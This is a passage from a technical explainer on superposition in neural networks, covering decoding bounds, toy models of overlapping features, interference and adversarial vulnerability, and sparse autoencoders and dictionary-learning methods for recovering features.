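With ReLU, this can't remove enough to change the growth with k. ReLU never reverses the order of two inputs, so if a neuron's output is always higher when a feature is on than when it is off, its weighted sum is too. A threshold on the weighted sum could therefore also tell whether the feature is on. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for on-off features and linear probes with thresholds, so the bound also applies to neurons with ReLU or any other activation function that never decreases. The argument doesn't apply to functions such as GELU, which is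 common in language models and decreases slightly before it rises.

Yet ReLU helped in the small examples. It made recovery exact for a single active feature with three vectors in the plane, and it let one number hold two rare features almost perfectly. These gains are consistent with the lower bound because they depend on most combinations being rare, while the bound applies to decoders that must succeed on every combination of k features. The bound also covers only decoders that apply an activation function to a single weighted sum. Garg and colleagues leave decoders with two layers as an open problem.

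### The typical case

A network doesn't have to decode every possible combination of features. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, also analyse a weaker guarantee, that a set of k active features chosen before the codes are drawn at random will be decoded correctly with high probability. Order k log m dimensions are enough for this, even with plain dot products.

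Vompa derives an explicit formula that also allows the features to have different values. With the active set fixed, the error in one reading is a sum of at most k random overlaps, which partly cancel. The chance that it exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying by m bounds the chance that any of the m readings fails. If we want this to be at most p, we need

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/p)/ε²

The worst-case proof needed every single overlap to be below ε/k, whereas this one needs only their sum to be below ε. Vompa also reserves a share α of the allowed error for outside noise, which replaces ε by (1 − α)ε. Here is what the formula gives for a million features with 100 active:

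| Allowed error ε | Share for noise α | Chance of failure p | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 15,300 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 in a million | 22,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 61,200 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 382,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1,530,000 |

With the constant set to one, k ln m would be 1,380. The actual requirement is 11 times larger in the mildest case, and in the last row it exceeds the number of features. The typical-case figure of 15,300 is close to the worst-case figure of 20,000, which left the constant out, so orders of growth without their constants are of little use for estimating what a particular network needs. Reducing the chance of failure p increases d only slightly because p appears inside a logarithm, but improving accuracy increases d much faster because d grows with 1/ε².

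The formula is slightly conservative. A normal approximation to the interference gives about 13,000 dimensions for the first row. Vompa tested a similar approximation on dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, with 40,000 random trials per setting, and found that it predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. Limiting noise and interference separately is also conservative, since only their sum has to stay below ε.

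### Why the two guarantees don't conflict

In the first row of the table, which has 15,300 dimensions, two random codes typically overlap by 0.008. Interference from 100 codes chosen without regard to their overlaps has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so an error of 0.5 is about six standard deviations away.

For any inactive feature, we can search the dictionary for the 100 codes that overlap with it most. Among a million overlaps, the 100 largest are all positive and average about 0.032. If exactly those 100 features are active, the inactive feature's readout is about 3.2 instead of 0. Every feature has such a set, but someone who chooses a set before seeing the codes will almost never pick one.

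The typical-case formula can also give the quadratic growth. To decode all 10⁴⁴² sets of on-off features correctly with the same codes, we can make the chance of failure for each set smaller than 1 in 10⁴⁴². The logarithm in the formula then grows from 19 to about 1,030, which is roughly k ln(m/k). Multiplying it by the k already in front gives a factor of k², and d is about 826,000. Random codes used as their own probes can't do much better, because the 100 worst overlaps add up to more than 0.5 until d passes 600,000.

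A network uses the same dictionary for every text it processes, so its codes must work for many active sets. They don't have to work for every possible set, because the network processes only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If we fix a trillion active sets in advance, random codes need about 37,400 dimensions to have a 99 per cent chance of working for all of them. This is less than two and a half times the number needed for a single set.

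The formulas for random directions also give the number of active features that fit into a vector of a given size. The following numbers are for a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the width of the Llama model mentioned at the beginning. Linear readings may be off by up to 0.5, while basis pursuit recovers the values exactly.

| Decoder | Guarantee | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products | every set | 5 |
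| Dot products | one set, 99 per cent of the time | 26 |
| Basis pursuit | every set | just under 150 |
| Basis pursuit | nearly every set | about 370 |

In the typical case, the dimensions needed grow roughly in proportion to k for both dot products and basis pursuit, but basis pursuit still fits 14 times as many features. Switching from a worst-case to a typical-case guarantee makes more difference for dot products, as expected, because their worst-case requirement grows roughly as k², while that of basis pursuit grows roughly as k.

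The typical-case guarantee assumes that the active features and their values are independent of the codes, which probably doesn't hold in trained networks. Training shapes the codes on the combinations of features that occur, and it can place features that appear together close to each other, as it did with word embeddings. This may make the readings better or worse than the formula predicts. Vompa regards the connection to language models as speculative for similar reasons.

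### Can better directions beat random ones?

For inputs without any pattern, hardly. Suppose we scale each probe so that it responds with exactly 1 to its own feature. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the squared response to another feature, averaged over all pairs, is then at least

(m − d)/(d(m − 1))

When m is much larger than d, this bound is almost exactly 1/d, the value for random codes. The bound holds for every choice of representation vectors and linear probes.

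The reason is that the features have to share d dimensions. In any dictionary that spans the space, each feature has a share hᵢ between 0 and 1, called its *leverage*, and the shares add up to d. Even the best probe for feature i has squared responses to the other features that add up to 1/hᵢ − 1. This total is 1 for a share of one half and 99 for a share of one hundredth. If the shares start out equal, shifting some from one group of features to another raises the first group's totals by more than it lowers the second's, so equal shares give the lowest average total. Random codes come very close to equal shares.

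This also explains why corrected probes help less as m grows. The corrected probe for "cat" removed all the interference when there were two features in the plane, but with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, ideal probes and ideal directions together could reduce the average squared interference by only 0.4 per cent.

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released dictionaries (sets of feature directions), 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. With the best possible linear probes, every dictionary had about 0.5 to 20 per cent more interference than a random one of the same size. They also calculated how many features must be active before some feature becomes unreadable, meaning that no linear probe with a threshold can separate all the inputs where it is on from all those where it is off. The released dictionaries reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer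 active features than random ones. This is a worst-case result about a single feature, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The extra interference and the uneven shares seem to come from something the model learned, not from the way sparse autoencoders learn. When Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders by the same recipe on a copy of a model with random weights, the interference fell to within 0.7 per cent of the minimum in all ten layers they compared.

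## How trained networks arrange overlapping features

Random codes give every feature almost the same share of the available dimensions, whereas training can give some features a larger share and drop others. To study what determines each feature's share, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network in 2022 with more features than dimensions. Much of the later work on superposition starts from their model.

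### The toy model

The network receives m feature values, z₁ to zₘ. Each is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the representation vectors, turns these values into an activation vector with d entries, and a decoder tries to get them back:

x = Wz

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The estimate for feature i is ReLU(aᵢ·x + bᵢ), so each representation vector is also its own probe vector, as with random codes. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimise the average of

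I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + Iₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

where the *importance* Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |aᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. The best solution gives each of the d most important features its own dimension and drops the rest.

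With the ReLU, the solution depends on how sparse the features are. For five features of different importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements:

- When all the features are always active, the two most important ones get a dimension each and the other three disappear.
- When each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, the four most important ones form two pairs that point in opposite directions.
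- When each is zero 90 per cent of the time, all five spread out as a pentagon.

### Two opposite features in one dimension

The simplest case of sharing is the earlier one-dimensional example, x = z₁ − z₂, where a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. Errors occur only when both features are active. If z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.4, then x = 0.5 and the estimates without a bias are 0.5 and 0. Both are too low by 0.4, the smaller feature value.

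The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. If each feature is active with probability p, the expected error for the two features together is therefore p²/3. If the network instead stores only feature 1 and always outputs the average value, p/2, for feature 2, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability of being active | Error when one feature is dropped | Error when both share the dimension |
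|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.16, because it also causes errors on the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a range of sparsities and importances and found that the solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to another, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

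### What the bias removes

The ReLU alone removes only negative interference. When five vectors of length 1 form a pentagon, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active with the value 1, the ReLU sets the two outputs at −0.81 to zero but leaves the two neighbours' outputs at 0.31.

A negative bias can remove the interference between five features whose vectors are evenly spaced in two dimensions. If each vector has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45, an active feature with the value 1 gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours get 0.448 − 0.45 = −0.002, which the ReLU turns into zero. All five features can then be read without error, as long as their values are 0 or 1 and only one is active.

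In the toy model the values vary, and the same bias distorts the weaker ones. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.275, and anything below about 0.31 comes out as zero. Training has to balance this distortion against the interference, and in the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained, the learned bias was only slightly negative.

### Active alone or active together

Suppose two features that are not neighbours in this pentagon are both active with the value 1. Each lowers the other's reading to 1.45 × (1 − 0.81) − 0.45, which is below zero, so the decoder outputs zero for both. The feature between them is inactive, but it receives 0.31 from each, so the decoder outputs about 0.45 for it.

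*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes *alternating* interference, where one of two overlapping features is active and disturbs the reading of the other, from *simultaneous* interference, where both are active. Training tolerates alternating interference more. An inactive feature should read zero, so a ReLU can remove any negative disturbance and, with a bias, small positive ones. When a feature is active, a disturbance in either direction changes its value. Simultaneous interference is also much rarer. If two independent features are each active one time in a hundred, exactly one is active in about 2 per cent of inputs and both are active in 0.01 per cent.

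An input to a language model probably has dozens of active features, so a feature is hardly ever active alone. But the argument still works if each feature overlaps strongly with only a few others that are rarely active with it. The toy model tends towards this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together point in opposite directions, while features that always occur together are at right angles if there is room. With two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, each set got its own nearly orthogonal axes, and almost all the overlap was between the sets.

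### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room features get, Elhage and colleagues divide the number of dimensions by the total squared length of the representation vectors:

D* = d / (|a₁|² + … + |aₘ|²)

The squared length is close to 1 for a feature the network represents and close to 0 for one it drops, so D* is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, D* stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the features formed opposite pairs.

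A second measure gives the share of a single feature:

Dᵢ = |aᵢ|² / Σⱼ(âᵢ·aⱼ)²

Here âᵢ is aᵢ rescaled to length 1, so the denominator measures how crowded that direction is. A feature at right angles to all the others has Dᵢ = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, each corner of a triangle in the plane has 2/3, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. In trained toy models, the values cluster at fractions like these.

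The Dᵢ can't add up to more than d, because each is at most the feature's leverage, and the leverages add up to d. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that when the Dᵢ do add up to d, the features must fall into groups that don't interfere with one another. Their example has "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in a plane and "heads" and "tails" as an opposite pair along a third axis. The Dᵢ then add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which uses all three dimensions.

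Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model. The measures also describe only the geometry, and some decoders can recover features from a geometry when others can't. Shi and colleagues therefore propose a *packing degree*, the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy. For example, two sparse yes-or-no features that point in opposite directions each have a Dᵢ of 1/2, whichever decoder is used. Their packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with linear probes if the probes must explain more than half of each feature's variance.

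### When overlap helps

Interference can also make a reading more accurate. Suppose two features always have the same value and share one dimension, with a₁ = a₂ = 0.71. The reading for feature 1 is 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, where the second term is interference. Because z₂ = z₁, the reading equals z₁, which is the correct value.

Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference* and give a general condition for it. Take the covariance matrix of the features, which records how their values vary together. If its rank is at most d, the m features really vary in only d independent ways, and a linear decoder can recover all of them. The best vectors then come from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Once the bias has taken care of the averages, the interference in the reading for feature i is

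(1 − |aᵢ|²)zᵢ

This is always a fixed fraction of the signal, and it supplies exactly what the feature's own short vector leaves out.

This solution also uses shorter vectors. Their squared lengths sum to d, whereas storing m features with a filter for interference takes a total of about m. Many networks are trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favours the shorter vectors.

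Real text meets the condition only approximately. Prieto and colleagues tested what happens in this case by training an autoencoder, similar to the one in the toy model, on Wikipedia text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, after removing very common ones such as prepositions, and each feature had the value 1 if its word occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs.

With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main directions. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, and PCA on the data alone gave the same circle. Although no two month vectors were orthogonal, a linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the months' variance.

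For other words, the network needed both interference from related words and a ReLU with a negative bias. It could barely recover "Beatles" when that was the only active feature. In real passages it recovered more than half of the word's variance, because related words, such as the band members' surnames, raised the estimate. Interference improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the estimate down. In a network with 800 dimensions, linear decoders passed the researchers' threshold for only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder.

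This arrangement recovers unusual combinations poorly. In the two-feature example, an input with only feature 1 active gives 0.5 for both features. "Christmas" on its own came out at 0.2 instead of 1, because the network relied on words like "December" for the rest. A passage that mentions Christmas among unrelated words therefore gets a weaker estimate for "Christmas". Summed word embeddings had a similar weakness with randomly chosen words.

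Placing related words close together also makes a successful decoder's output harder to interpret, because a high reading for "Christmas" may partly be a reading of "December". Even words whose values the network recovered badly were clustered by topic, such as medicine or astronomy, so a word's meaningful position is weak evidence that the vector holds that particular word.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish *incidental* interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from *structural* interference, where related features share dimensions because their relationship matters. Co-occurrence seems to be enough to explain the circle of weekdays, which they suggest as an example of structural interference. Prieto and colleagues got such a circle from word counts in a second collection of web text, using an autoencoder that only had to reproduce which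 words occurred.

Co-occurrence can't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers occurred together more often than chance. Circles similar to the helices in language models still appeared, because the network represents sines and cosines to do the addition. Keeping only the directions that represent these sines and cosines left 94 per cent accuracy, while removing them left 3 per cent.

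### Interference as an opening for attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer, although the right answer hasn't changed. Superposition offers a way to construct one. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their interference partly cancels, but an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each sign so that all the interference pushes one reading in the same direction.

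In the toy model, the size of the effect follows from Dᵢ. If the representation vector has length 1, a change of total length η in the feature values can move the reading for feature i by as much as

η√(Σⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)²) = η/√Dᵢ

before the ReLU. For a feature with its own dimension this is η, and for one in an opposite pair it is 1.41η. The squared error therefore grows like 1/Dᵢ, the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found about this pattern when they limited attacks to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

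Their attacks changed the features directly, while real attackers change pixels or words. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on the input of classifiers. It treated each class as a feature and measured the overlap between *class vectors*. The dot product of a class vector with the last activation vector gives the score for that class. The class vectors are rows of the weight matrix, so nobody has to estimate them.

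Their first networks were linear. Each input entry was a piece of evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence in total. For such a network, the attack that best moves the answer from class s to class t changes each entry in proportion to

v·(wₜ − wₛ)

where v is the direction that the entry adds to the activation vector, and wₛ and wₜ are the two class vectors. If the directions overlap, evidence for unrelated classes also affects the choice between s and t, and the attack uses it. Attacks that a standard search algorithm found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction.

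When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its class directions became orthogonal, and all 1,000 attacks failed. Any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the correct answer. This is good evidence that overlap makes these networks vulnerable to attack, although the networks compared also differ in width.

The same experiments may explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs had a strong shared pattern of correlations, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent transferred.

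Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. One attack altered an image of a truck so that the network classified it as a car, and this also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". For each attack, they compared the score changes for all classes except the original and target with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

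Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of the activation vectors from 29 to 6, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations concern the form of an attack, though, and are little evidence of how easily it succeeds. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' resistance to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the layer got narrower. Giving the classes more room made the attacks less dependent on overlap but didn't protect the network, so the network must have other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues accept this limit, and argue that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary.

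### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

If overlap between features were the main reason attacks succeed, training a network on attacked inputs (*adversarial training*) should reduce the overlap. Elhage and colleagues predicted that making a network robust would mean giving up superposition and representing fewer features. In their toy model, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attack vectors 80 per cent as long as the input vector.

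Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction on image classifiers. Since they didn't know the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations and calculated what share pᵢ of the total activity each learned direction had. The number of *effective features* is

F = e^H, with H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the shares. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a result above 1 as superposition. On toy models, where the amount of superposition is known, these estimates correlated with the true values at 0.94.

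Adversarial training raised the number of effective features, F, in some cases and lowered it in others. With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value, and with ten it fell by up to 60 per cent. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while networks with 512 gained them. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many.

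Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to cut features. They don't explain some patterns, including cases where mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it below its starting value.

This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, but it is compatible with the finding that overlap can create weaknesses, partly because the two measures respond to different changes. Stevinson and colleagues' measure depends on the angles between class vectors, and the number of classes is fixed. F does not depend on angles, so it rises if a network starts to use the same directions more evenly, even though their overlaps stay the same. A wide layer may also have room for additional features at right angles to the old ones, so an increase in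 effective features needn't increase interference.

Findings on ResNet-18 conflict more directly. According to Shi and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of this network more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues found a larger number of effective features in its late layers. Both results depend on how well a sparse autoencoder captures the features, and factors other than superposition could affect either measure. A better test would compare the angles between hidden features before and after adversarial training, but that requires knowing the features' directions.

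## Recovering the parts when their directions are unknown

Researchers can look up the representation vectors in a toy model, but in a language model they see only activation vectors and have two problems to solve. *Sparse inference* takes one activation vector and a given dictionary and finds which features are active and how strongly. *Dictionary learning* finds the dictionary from a large collection of activation vectors. If a method returns the wrong features, the error could come from either step.

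### Finding the active features with a known dictionary

The text with cat = 3 and happy = 5 had the activation vector x = (6, 4), built from the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the dictionary also has a "formal" feature with the representation vector (0, 1), and the text isn't formal. The dot products of x with the three vectors are 6, 6.8 and 4, so every reading is too high and "formal" looks active.

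With three features in two dimensions, no set of probe vectors removes all the interference. The values (6, 0, 4) also produce x, so x has two explanations with two active features each. Basis pursuit chooses the correct one, because its values add up to 8 instead of 10. (It would choose wrongly if the text really were formal, with cat = 6.)

*Matching pursuit* picks one feature at a time:

1. The largest dot product is 6.8, so give "happy" the value 6.8 and subtract its contribution from x. The remainder is (1.92, −1.44).
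2. The dot products with the remainder are 1.92, 0 and −1.44, so give "cat" the value 1.92.

These are the right features, but their values should be 5 and 3. The first step counted part of the contribution from "cat" as "happy". *Orthogonal matching pursuit* refits the values of all the chosen features after every step, which gives exactly 5 and 3 here. Neither method drops a feature that an early step chose by mistake.

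*ISTA*, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the values together. It looks for the values hᵢ that minimise

½|x − h₁a₁ − … − hₘaₘ|² + λ(|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

The first term measures how much of x the values leave unexplained. The second favours small totals, as basis pursuit does, and λ sets the balance between the two. All values start at zero. If r is the current remainder, each step does the following:

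1. Add η(aᵢ·r) to every value hᵢ, where η is the step size.
2. Move every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.16, the example develops like this:

| Step | Cat | Happy | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 3.32 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.46 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 3.40 | 4.10 | 0.58 |
| 96 | 2.96 | 4.84 | 0 |
| Limit | 2.90 | 4.90 | 0 |

"Formal" starts out active and drops to zero at step 96, a correction that matching pursuit can't make. The second term makes the final values 0.1 too low, but refitting the two active features gives exactly 3 and 5. *FISTA*, a faster version, carries each step further in the direction of the previous change and switches "formal" off after about 25 steps.

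*Iterative hard thresholding* keeps only the k largest values after each adjustment and doesn't shrink them. With k = 2, it drops "formal" at the first step, and the two remaining values then approach 3 and 5. The user has to know k to use this method.

### Learning the dictionary

The classical way to learn a dictionary starts with random directions and runs FISTA on many activation vectors to estimate their feature values. It then holds those values fixed, changes the directions to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps. Each direction can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise longer directions with smaller values would lower the penalty without reconstructing the activations any better.

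Data in which the parts occur in different combinations can reveal their directions. In a space with many dimensions, the activation vectors for inputs with only "cat" and "happy" active lie in one plane, and those for inputs with only "cat" and "formal" active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of "cat".

The method assumes that activation vectors are sparse sums. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested this assumption by fitting dictionaries and estimating the number of active features from the sum of their values divided by the largest value. On artificial data, the estimate was close to the true number up to about 20, then levelled off. The token embeddings of all the models they tried, including GPT-2 and several versions of BERT, came out much sparser than normally distributed vectors. This supports the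 assumption, but vectors can be sparse sums even if the fitted directions are wrong.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns the dictionary without a search for each input. It has an encoder, which estimates the feature values, and a decoder, which adds up the learned directions âᵢ:

hᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = h₁â₁ + h₂â₂ + …

Training adjusts the probe vectors bᵢ, the biases cᵢ and the directions âᵢ together, so that x̂ comes close to x while few of the hᵢ are active. Most versions also add a constant vector to x̂. Some autoencoders use the same sparsity penalty as ISTA. A *TopK* autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest values, and a *JumpReLU* autoencoder sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

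The encoder needs only one forward pass, which saves a lot of time. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design with few connections in which the encoder and a search method, orthogonal matching pursuit, chose about 82 per cent of the same features. The encoder processed 2.6 times as many inputs per second as the search. For an ordinary, densely connected autoencoder, the search was about 11,000 times slower.

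A fixed encoder gains this speed by giving up some accuracy, and researchers call the loss the *amortisation gap*. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives the correct value for "cat" when "happy" is the other active feature, but its result is 3 too low when "formal" is active instead with the value 4. The best probe vector depends on which other features are active, but a fixed encoder can't change it from one input to the next.

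*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for on-off features with random noise. If a feature's representation vector is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other feature's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is active. This covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but not TopK, where whether one feature is active depends on the readings of all the others.

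### Known parts in new combinations

A decoder that has found the true parts should still work when those parts occur in combinations it hasn't seen. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activation vectors whose true dictionary they knew.

Each input had at most k active features with values between 0 and 1, and the task was to tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the dictionary in the training inputs, and only with features from the second half in the held-out inputs. Training also included inputs without feature 1 that drew on the whole dictionary, so the held-out inputs contained no new features.

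A linear probe can fail on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. For example, let the three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane represent the features, with the first vector twice as long as the others. A probe is trained to detect z₁ > 0.5 on inputs where either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 are active. A probe that computes 2z₁ − z₃ and applies a threshold of 1 solves this task perfectly, because features 1 and 3 never occur together in training. When they do occur together, the probe gives a positive result only if z₁ > 0.5 + z₃/2, and its accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

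When feature values are non-negative, each pair of features fills its own sector of the plane, so a decoder can tell from the vector which pair is active and then recover both values. But an SAE trained on such data assigned a pair it had not seen in training to the sectors of pairs it had seen. Adding a layer to its encoder made it nearly perfect on the pairs it had seen, but it still got the new pair wrong.

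For larger dictionaries, Barin-Pacela and colleagues matched each learned feature with a true one and averaged the correlations between their values, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. Their "oracle" was FISTA run with the true dictionary, and they varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000. The oracle scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on held-out ones, where about 97 per cent of its answers were correct.

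The oracle learns nothing from the training set, so unfamiliar combinations can't explain its lower held-out score. Nearly half of the features never occur in the held-out inputs, which may make the correlations less reliable. Whatever the cause, the activation vectors contained enough information to solve the task at every size.

#### Replacing the encoder

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the poor recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, and scores were mostly between 0.15 and 0.4 with either the encoder or FISTA. The alternating method, which learned its own dictionary, scored 0.75 to 0.95.

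The SAEs had learned the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. A ReLU encoder activated about 120 features when 10 were truly active, and fewer than one in a hundred of those it activated were correct. A TopK encoder activated the right number of features, but almost all of them were the wrong ones.

TopK autoencoders with 100 features were an exception. Their directions had a cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 on held-out combinations when it used those directions as its dictionary. But only about half of the features the encoder chose were correct, and in another experiment of the same size the complete TopK autoencoder never scored above 0.45. So the encoder can also limit performance, even when the dictionary is good.

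#### The collapse at large sizes

The alternating method also failed as the number of features grew. With up to 500 features, it beat a linear probe on held-out combinations, with 92 per cent accuracy against 83. With 10,000 features, its recovery score fell to about 0.3, though the score was still similar for familiar and held-out combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem.

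The amount of data may explain part of this collapse. The experiments used 5,000 training inputs at every size. With 10 active features out of 100, each feature occurs in about 500 of those inputs, but with 10 active out of 10,000, it occurs in about five. A separate test varied the number of training inputs, but only with 100 features. The alternating method scored about 0.5 with 100 inputs and 0.98 with 1,000. With 100 inputs, each feature occurred about ten times, as often as in the 5,000-feature case where performance collapsed.

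More data did not help the autoencoders in that test, so a shortage of examples can't explain their failure at this size. ReLU and TopK versions stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

#### Real activation vectors

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so the tests on real models measured something else. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the estimated feature values for eight text-classification datasets, with labels such as a person's profession or the topic of a news article. Average accuracies were as follows:

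| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector itself | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Alternating method with FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the alternating method beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. On both models, it beat the activation vector itself by only about 0.2 points. These tests held out no combinations of features, so they don't test for the failure seen in the artificial data. They show that a search for each input is practical with 16,384 directions, and that it doesn't lose information that a classifier could use.

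### More search or a better dictionary

Vompa tried to improve the encoder by adding iterative hard thresholding. In the resulting *IHT-SAE*, a TopK encoder makes the first guess. Each further step computes the remainder, takes its dot products with the learned directions, adds a learned multiple of these products to the values, and keeps the k largest. Vompa compared it with an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit on a layer of the image encoder in CLIP and a layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. All versions could use 32 active features.

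"Added loss" in the table is the increase in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation vector.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, no extra steps | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 steps | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
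| IHT, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four steps halved the added loss, and further steps reduced it only slightly more. On Qwen, four steps made no clear difference to the added loss and further steps increased it, while matching pursuit cut it by more than half.

Vompa attributes the difference to the sizes of the feature values. In Qwen, a few values are enormous and the rest fall off steeply. Matching pursuit removes the largest contributions first, so they no longer interfere with the readings of the weak features. In CLIP, the values are more even, so the choice of method matters less. This fits the earlier calculation, which showed that one strong feature can obscure many weak ones.

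The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because every version trained its own dictionary. Matching pursuit may have found better values on Qwen, or training with it may have produced better directions. One could separate these effects by running matching pursuit on the dictionary from an IHT-SAE, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did with FISTA. Their result suggests that the dictionary matters more, but they used artificial values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is weak evidence about a model with extreme values.

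All versions explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance on Qwen, although their added losses differed threefold. A few huge values probably account for most of that variance. If so, training to minimise squared error does little to make the small contributions accurate, even if the model's predictions depend on them.

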